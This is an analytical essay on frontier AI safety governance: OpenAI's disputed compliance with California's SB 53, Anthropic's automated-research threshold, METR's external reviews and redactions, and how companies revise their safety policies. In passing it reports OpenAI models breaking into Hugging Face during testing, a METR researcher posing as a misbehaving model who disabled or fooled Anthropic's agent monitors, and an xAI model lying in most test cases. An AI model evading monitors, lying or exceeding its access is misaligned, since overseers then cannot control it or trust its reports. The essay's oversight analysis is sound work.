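The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and rated it High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by not putting in place the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with that rating, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

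The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's framework. For models rated High in cybersecurity, the column of required safeguards includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, with no further condition. The neighbouring column describes the danger that a model able to get around OpenAI's technical controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk. The sentence describing this danger begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

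OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both abilities. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

The Midas Project has the better reading because the requirement is in the column for requirements, which is also where OpenAI limited safeguards to particular circumstances, such as external deployment, when it wanted to. AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin wrote that "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me", and Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion.

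OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the framework, though. A second table lists a safeguards report on misalignment as a possible response to long-range autonomy in any model rated High. This entry would add little for cybersecurity if a High rating there were enough by itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written before the dispute, took the stricter view but added the word "probably". The doubt therefore existed before the dispute, and OpenAI could have resolved it before it started using the model.

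Even on OpenAI's reading, it is unclear whether the model was exempt. The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Some results supported its view, including the model's failure to solve any of the challenges in Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI also wrote that its own cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

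OpenAI also treated doubt about the two abilities in opposite ways. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability, but it did not apply the misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. If it had applied the "cannot rule out" standard to both, the safeguards would probably have applied under its own interpretation.

The safeguards were not fully in place. OpenAI had been monitoring its models' internal use for five months, but only by reviewing activity afterwards. The company wrote that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. Without this candid disclosure, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case. The disclosure also means the legal question is mostly whether the requirement applied. Good faith might excuse a misleading statement under SB 53, but the law has no similar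 exception for failing to follow a framework.

### What the Attorney General did

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later, Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). By early December, his office had apparently announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had promised to clarify the wording in a future version of the framework, but had not yet published one.

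The disagreement returned in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts again questioned whether the company had the required misalignment safeguards. California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI for more information, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

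California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

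Bonta has not had to explain publicly why he chose those claims, but SB 53 would have been poorly suited to the case. It offers only a limited penalty for breaking a framework, while a court can order a company to stop causing a nuisance. Under SB 53, he might also have had to win the dispute over the table. The older laws let him challenge the conduct directly, regardless of what OpenAI had promised in its framework.

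### One policy for the public and another for the law

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost four months after the Midas Project's complaint. In it, OpenAI says that this is its framework under SB 53. OpenAI also still uses its Preparedness Framework, which, according to OpenAI's announcement (2026), includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic had similarly separated its legal and voluntary policies in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy.

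A company has legitimate reasons to keep its voluntary policy separate from the document it publishes to comply with the law. If it could be penalized for breaking any promise in its policy, its lawyers would want to remove the ambitious ones. Legal definitions may also differ from those its researchers find useful. OpenAI's voluntary policy, for example, concerns harm to thousands of people, while SB 53 covers harm to more than 50. But the two documents also differ in how much they require the company to do.

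| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity | Safeguards against misalignment, under the disputed wording | "Appropriate" safeguards, with no specific rule |
| Critical cyber abilities | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI may approve further development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable |
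| Changes to the document | Reviewed at least yearly, with no deadline for publishing changes | Changelog with reasons for material updates, within 30 days |

The Frontier Governance Framework describes its top tier of cyber abilities in almost the same words as "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI deleted the halt rule from the Preparedness Framework, the Frontier Governance Framework would still be accurate and would need no edits. If only the Frontier Governance Framework counts under SB 53, the deletion would not be a material modification, and OpenAI would not have to justify it. OpenAI could then continue developing a Critical model without breaking its legal framework, and readers might learn of the deletion only by comparing versions of the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

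The same division would matter for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which ended the company's unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic explained that decision at length, but if its voluntary policy falls outside the law, SB 53 did not require an explanation.

Bonta could challenge this view of the law. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices. OpenAI could answer that the law requires one framework and that the company has clearly named one. Relying on either argument would be unwise until a court has considered the question.

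Even if the duty to justify changes does not cover the voluntary policies, the ban on misleading statements still does. OpenAI would risk breaking the law if it deleted the halt rule in private, left the old version on its website and kept telling people that it would halt. SB 53 may penalize a company for lying about a voluntary promise but allow it to drop the promise without giving a reason.

The Frontier Governance Framework handles changes better than the older policy. Besides publishing a changelog, OpenAI must present material updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are necessary. The company has also left some parts open to change. It calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and sets no tiers for it, and it warns that most of its tiers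 for loss of control "may evolve substantially". Those tiers cover a model's autonomy and its ability to evade monitoring, which were at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

### Other states and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the model of SB 53 and also relies mainly on companies to describe their own safety practices. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and the penalty for a repeated violation can reach $3 million.

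Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, two years earlier than California's abandoned proposal would have. An auditor with enough access could answer questions that the public documents leave open, such as how widely OpenAI used GPT-5.3-Codex internally and whether the company's monitoring could stop a harmful action in time. But an annual audit might come months after a release, and it would not settle what an ambiguous rule meant. Model Republic points out that no independent body resolves disputes over what a rule means before a company releases a model.

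The European Union gives its regulator a larger role. Developers can voluntarily sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign send their full safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, while the public may get only summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, draws the same contrast between California's public reports and Europe's disclosures to regulators.

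OpenAI's document shows the difference, since it is both the company's complete framework in California and the public summary of a separate framework for the EU. OpenAI also writes that it documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. This would be among the most useful information for outsiders. For example, a regulator who knew in advance that OpenAI's case for accepting a model's risk depended on its monitors could ask for a new assessment when the monitors failed.

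Under the code, OpenAI also updates its model report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. For its most capable models, it considers every six months whether the report needs an update. It may decide against one if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the code's criteria, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception saves work on a model that will soon be out of date, but customers may keep using the old model long after its successor is released.

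The main problem with publishing details is that attackers can read them, and sending them to a regulator instead avoids this. It also lets the company disclose more without giving secrets to its competitors. But if the AI Office accepts a weak argument, researchers and journalists may never see enough to object. The EU's maximum penalty is large enough to matter to a big company, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

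### The White House accord and federal pre-emption

On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. The accord is a voluntary statement of principles that commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. It does not change what companies must publish under state law, but a company that falsely claimed to follow it could violate California law if the claim concerned catastrophic risk.

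The federal government could do more to change these duties by overriding, or pre-empting, state law. In July 2025, Congress dropped a proposal to ban states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, according to the California Department of Justice. President Trump later signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so California's rules remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

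Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have since introduced the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes it as essentially a federal version of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with public frameworks, model reports, and reporting on incidents and internal use. One national set of rules would spare companies from following several similar ones and could cover developers that the state laws do not reach.

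In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the company might want to prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also protect its lead by hindering competitors.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers meet the incident-reporting requirements by complying with a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. The law has no similar provision for safety frameworks or the reasons for changing them. If Congress pre-empted the framework requirements, companies would have to justify their changes only if the federal law also required it.

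## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and METR's reviews

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a share prospectus that it had met its policy's threshold for automated AI research. Its remaining promises to delay a model depend on this threshold. Five days earlier, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had published the results of an eleven-week study of the same question using Anthropic's internal data. Outsiders had therefore examined some of the evidence before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

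### Two ways to meet the threshold

The threshold concerns AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. It expects models to be strongest there, and faster progress in AI could bring on all the other dangers quickly. It considers the threshold met if either

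- its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five, or
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is automating AI research.

The second route requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the usual rate. Anthropic compares the new rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly explain much of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to produce further acceleration if it continues.

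Doubling the rate means making two years' usual progress in one. In the policy's example, a company normally uses three times as much computing power each year and makes its methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so at double the rate the company gains 81-fold in a single year. In general,

speed-up = log(new yearly gain) ÷ log(old yearly gain).

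By this formula, a company that gained 18-fold in a year instead of ninefold has sped up by only about 1.3 times. Doubling the pace would require an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows threefold, methods must improve 27-fold to reach that, which is three ordinary years of improvement in one.

Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Staff who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for their experiments to run.

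### What changed in April and July

Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February 2026. In the changelog entry for April, the company calls that version's changes "mostly clarificatory" but then says the revised threshold "involves some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent. Anthropic does not identify the substantive changes there, so readers cannot tell from the entry whether the threshold became easier or harder to meet.

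The July entry is much better because it describes a specific case that had come up in discussion, gives an answer and explains it. Suppose models have always improved ninefold a year, but the easy discoveries are running out, and Anthropic estimates that models would now improve only threefold a year without AI tools. With the tools, they still improve ninefold. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, since ninefold improvement would take two years without the tools and takes one with them, but the pace is the same as in the past. This does not meet the threshold under the July wording, which requires progress to double compared with both the past pace and the estimated pace without AI.

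Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue if the slowdown from other causes kept offsetting AI's contribution. It wrote that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

That reason is sound if runaway progress is the only concern, but some of the dangers at this threshold depend on how much of the research AI does, whatever the overall pace. A model that accounts for half of each year's progress, as in the example, would have many opportunities to sabotage its successors, and staff might struggle to follow its work. For anyone who had read the earlier wording as covering this case, the July version was a relaxation.

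### From February to August

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but found that possibility harder to rule out than before. In its Risk Report that month, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research.

METR (2026) reviewed that argument with access to non-public material and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support it. One weakness was Anthropic's use of a survey asking staff how much the model helped them. METR's own research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. A forum thread started by wunan early in 2026 had made a related complaint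 about an Anthropic system card. The company's tests of research ability were nearly saturated, with models scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart, and the median heavy user reported that their productivity had doubled.

METR criticized the quality of Anthropic's argument but did not establish that the risk was higher than Anthropic had claimed. The review also came late. It covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and Anthropic had already introduced Mythos Preview when METR published the review on 8 May.

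In the August Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low". ai.rud.is noted that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before because its best tests had saturated. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on evidence about the pace of progress, and its public and private accounts of that evidence differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two accounts. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

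METR later calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

### METR's eleven weeks

From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI.

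METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The estimates vary a good deal with the method.

| Measure | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
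| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall estimate for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| Employees' own estimates of their productivity with the newest internal model | About 12 times, on average |

According to METR, the figure may be lower with all developers included because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The employees' figure came partly from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, and METR considered those answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Answering took little effort, and one person working faster does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. Staff had reported about half as large a gain with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

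The 1.9 figure also uses a different baseline from Anthropic's threshold. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's policy compares it with the fastest extended period without significant AI help. If progress in that period was a quarter faster than in METR's baseline, the speed-up would be only about 1.5. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in research that is harder to judge.

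METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it called this very uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants. They also described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon make important contributions without human help, as reported in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work and was not confident in that finding.

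Outsiders could not have reproduced the estimate from public data, because part of the acceleration appears only in unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for the released model Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR attributed its own higher figure to the newer models. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its usual pace. He thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included.

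METR applied its findings to the threshold in a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not. But Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, thought from reading the investigators' report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

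These opinions differ less than they seem to. Someone who puts the chance of a crossing at 40% would call it plausible and still think it less likely than not. But the public August report gave readers little indication that the question was so close.

### The redactions

METR reported that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose that the company had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR conceded that the report did not make the evidence transparent and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

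METR also concluded that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The redactions limited how precisely it could describe the difference.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his post, in which he wrote that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions and that many of them matched his. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic was right to make the redactions but said the company was still weighing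 the pros and cons.

His argument is persuasive for withholding the methods. If a particular way of using AI makes research much faster, publishing it would help every competitor, including the careless ones. But his argument does not explain the wording of the August report. Anthropic could have written "about 2, and possibly more" without revealing any method, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Rivals might learn from the number alone how much automating research can achieve, but Anthropic let METR publish a similar number in November.

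McCandlish's two reasons are also hard for outsiders to separate, because a redaction that protects the public from a faster race will usually protect Anthropic's lead as well. A reviewer who has seen the unredacted text could report roughly how much of the missing material safety concerns alone would justify removing, without revealing any of it.

### Three filings in fifteen days

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus. Those versions and the system card for Anthropic's newest released model show this sequence.

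| Date | Document | What Anthropic disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
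| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold |

The last two entries can both be true. The August finding concerned earlier models and a rate of progress that Anthropic put just below twice the old rate, while Anthropic made the second finding "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Suppose progress is running at 1.8 times the old rate and the company forecasts that its next models will raise this to 2.3. No current model has met the threshold, and Mythos 5.2 was nowhere near replacing the research staff, but the forecast is enough because the policy's wording is "observe or expect".

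Counting expectations is sensible because benchmark scores reflect how productive research was months ago, when the company was building the models it has now tested. If Anthropic waited for the scores, it might not discover that it had crossed the threshold until the next generation of models was already in use.

This kind of finding is also the hardest to check. The filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR lists "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the evidence it could not discuss because of the redactions. Anthropic also did not explain what had changed in the eight days since the "may imminently meet" wording. It may have had new results, reconsidered after METR's report, or taken legal advice.

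In the same amendment, Anthropic deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The system card suggests the sentence was still true, at least for Mythos 5.2, so the deletion made the filing less clear. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A reader who followed only the policy's changelog would have missed the finding.

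### Why a prospectus is different

Publishing the finding in a prospectus gives Anthropic a stronger legal reason to be accurate. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue if the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, misstates an important fact or omits one needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A judgement about future models is partly an opinion, but the Supreme Court held in 2015, in a case about the company Omnicare, that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if a company omits important facts about its basis.

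The law protects investors, though, and bases what they can recover on their share losses. It gives nothing to people harmed by an AI system. Shareholders who lose money are also much more likely to sue over a danger the company played down than over one it exaggerated, so a lawyer unsure whether the threshold had been met would probably advise disclosing that it had. That bias is useful for a safety threshold, but it means the finding may reflect legal caution as well as the research data.

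The filings were also more useful than a web page because each dated version stayed public, so Zinner could see exactly which sentence Anthropic had added or deleted.

### What the finding set in motion

Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* describes the threshold as having activated Anthropic's security protocols, which overstates what the policy requires. At this threshold, Anthropic commits only to its plans for security research, central logs and testing, most of which it was already pursuing. A month earlier, it had declared one of these plans complete, the goal for finding jailbreaks.

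After announcing that it had met the threshold, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". The finding did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Since the February rewrite, its promises to delay "highly capable" models have also depended on what its competitors are doing.

Anthropic's phrasing of the finding leaves it unclear whether a Risk Report on its current models would need a full external review. In its list of plans, Anthropic promises Risk Reports with external review by at least one independent party. But its detailed rules require a full review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold but did not say that any current model had crossed it. On a strict reading, a report covering only those models would not need a full external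 review. Anthropic could settle the question by committing to a full review.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a post a restriction that the policy had not called for. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei argued that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and said the wait might grow over time. In the same post, he recommended a delay of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted.

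### Who reviews Anthropic, and on what terms

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

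Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve its choice. Reviewers must have expertise in testing for dangerous abilities and reasons to be candid. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. Anthropic may redact the reviewers' copy of the report only for legal reasons. It asks them to publish an assessment within 30 days that covers the report's reasoning and whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how the company treated them.

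METR's reviews have not all followed these terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected different terms in future, since METR had begun the work before Anthropic announced a new arrangement for independent evaluators. METR published this review 67 days after the public version of the August report, and its review of the section on automated research 83 days after. Neither review was mandatory, so the 30-day target may not have applied, and a thorough study is worth some delay. But by November, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

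The first review in the series, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through their own harmful actions. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Opus 4.6: the one published in February and a revision that METR expected Anthropic to publish.

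| Published | Subject | What METR worked from | What METR reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, plus other material | It had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Two versions of the report, with non-public evidence | It expected Anthropic to revise the public version |
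| 8 May 2026 | Automated research, February Risk Report | The report and non-public material | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, August Risk Report | The internal report only | The review was "relatively lightweight" |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, August Risk Report | The private report and other internal data | The risk was low, but a crossing was plausible |
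| 5 November 2026 | Acceleration at Anthropic | Eleven weeks of access to data and staff | Progress was about twice as fast as before |

The policy also requires Anthropic to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer could find that a report came out late or that nobody briefed the trust, but would not judge whether a risk rating was right. None of METR's reviews is a check of this kind. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the third party's findings, and it is unclear whether it has ever done so.

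### Depending on an invitation

METR takes no payment for this work and relies on donations, but the companies it assesses give it access and free usage credits. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them. METR's revenue does not, but much of its reputation comes from seeing information that others cannot. If Anthropic stopped inviting it, METR could no longer do a study like the one it published in November.

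So far, there is little sign that this has softened METR's conclusions. METR criticised the February report in May, and Anthropic then gave it more access. In November, METR said publicly that an Anthropic report had understated something important, days before Anthropic sold its shares. METR's staff also disagreed openly about the threshold, which would be surprising in an organisation anxious to please. But METR agreed with Anthropic in November that the risk was low, and we don't yet know how Anthropic would treat a reviewer who concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

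A company can also influence a review less visibly, by choosing what to show. METR acknowledged after the 2025 pilot that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game them. Direct access to the company's systems helps. In June, METR (2026) described how one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the software would have caught the attack almost at once if it had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to succeed. A reviewer who had only read Anthropic's description of the monitors could not have learned this.

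Amodei's September proposal for embedded evaluators would make such access routine, and he named METR as a suitable choice. McCandlish said the eleven-week study was separate from that plan but a good illustration of why evaluators are useful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported the proposal. METR had already done more limited work on OpenAI's models, including tests of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and what METR called a "brief independent investigation" of the Hugging Face incident.

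An embedded evaluator is more likely to find a problem that the company has missed, such as the switched-off filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. But METR's experience in November suggests that access alone will not be enough at either company. Its staff saw the evidence but could publish less than half of the most informative part. For outsiders, it matters at least as much as access whether the evaluator can publish without the company's consent and disclose that something is missing, and whether the company can end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding. Audits required by law, like those due in Illinois from 2028, at least do not depend on the company choosing to invite an evaluator.

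## What outsiders can check from public documents

METR could study Anthropic for eleven weeks only because Anthropic gave it access. Anyone can study what the companies publish. Researchers and campaigners mainly compare versions of a policy, score companies against criteria, or look for evidence that a company kept a promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines auditing as requiring "deep, secure access to non-public information", so none of these methods qualifies.

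### Comparing one version with the next

The Midas Project's public page, Watchtower, logs changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. The project also checks the policies against what the companies release. For example, it reports in Model Republic that in August 2025, a week after xAI set its 50% limit on lying, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied in 71.9% of cases. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The Midas Project thinks loss of control is arguably a greater danger in such models, because they act on the user's behalf.

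*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that xAI replaced this limit in June 2026 with a general statement about judging whether each risk is acceptable. xAI published no changelog for that revision or any earlier one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) noted that xAI's final policy left out the specific thresholds for dangerous abilities that its draft had set. Grok 4, released in July 2025, a month before the final policy, exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks. The public documents establish this order of events but not xAI's reasons.

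Outsiders can make comparisons like these only if someone kept the old text. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks, some of them from the Internet Archive. In nine cases a company had replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from the sentence defining which models its framework covered, so two people could have had copies of version 1.1 with different rules.

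Archives also have gaps. Anthropic publishes its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law. The framework's changelog covers four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the listed changes against the earlier texts.

Software can monitor far more pages than people can, but a person still has to decide which changes matter. ConductAtlas (2026) accurately compared copies of OpenAI's safety page from 2 June and 19 August, but classed the changes as "low severity". One change replaced a featured link to the Preparedness Framework with links to newer material, including the previous day's post in which OpenAI said it would revise that framework.

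### How much do changelogs leave out?

Zhu also measured how completely companies describe their own revisions. For eight revisions by six companies, Zhu traced each commitment from the old text to the new and found 392 material changes, such as a different threshold or a weaker obligation. The test was whether someone who read only the company's changelog or announcement would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Let M be the number of material changes, S the number the company did not mention at all, and P the number it mentioned only vaguely. Then

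- strict rate = (S + P) ÷ M = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 ≈ 64%
- lenient rate = S ÷ M = 118 ÷ 392 ≈ 30%.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision is a typical example of a vaguely described change. Its threshold for AI research had included a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. The new version referred only to "historical rates", but Google announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

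Longer explanations did not clearly help readers identify policy changes. Anthropic published over 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy but still omitted or blurred 58 of 86 changes. Redlines helped because they show every edit, though they don't show which edits matter. The redline for version 3.1 marked all five material changes, including two that Anthropic's written summaries omitted or blurred.

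Zhu reports that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. If those count as strengthenings, the share falls to just under half. A third of the additions came from a single revision by Meta, so the lower figure may understate the share for the other companies.

Companies were also less clear about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. They omitted or mentioned only vaguely 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. They omitted the two kinds about equally often, so nearly all of the difference came from vague mentions. A company that loosens a rule usually names the general subject, so a careful reader knows where to look.

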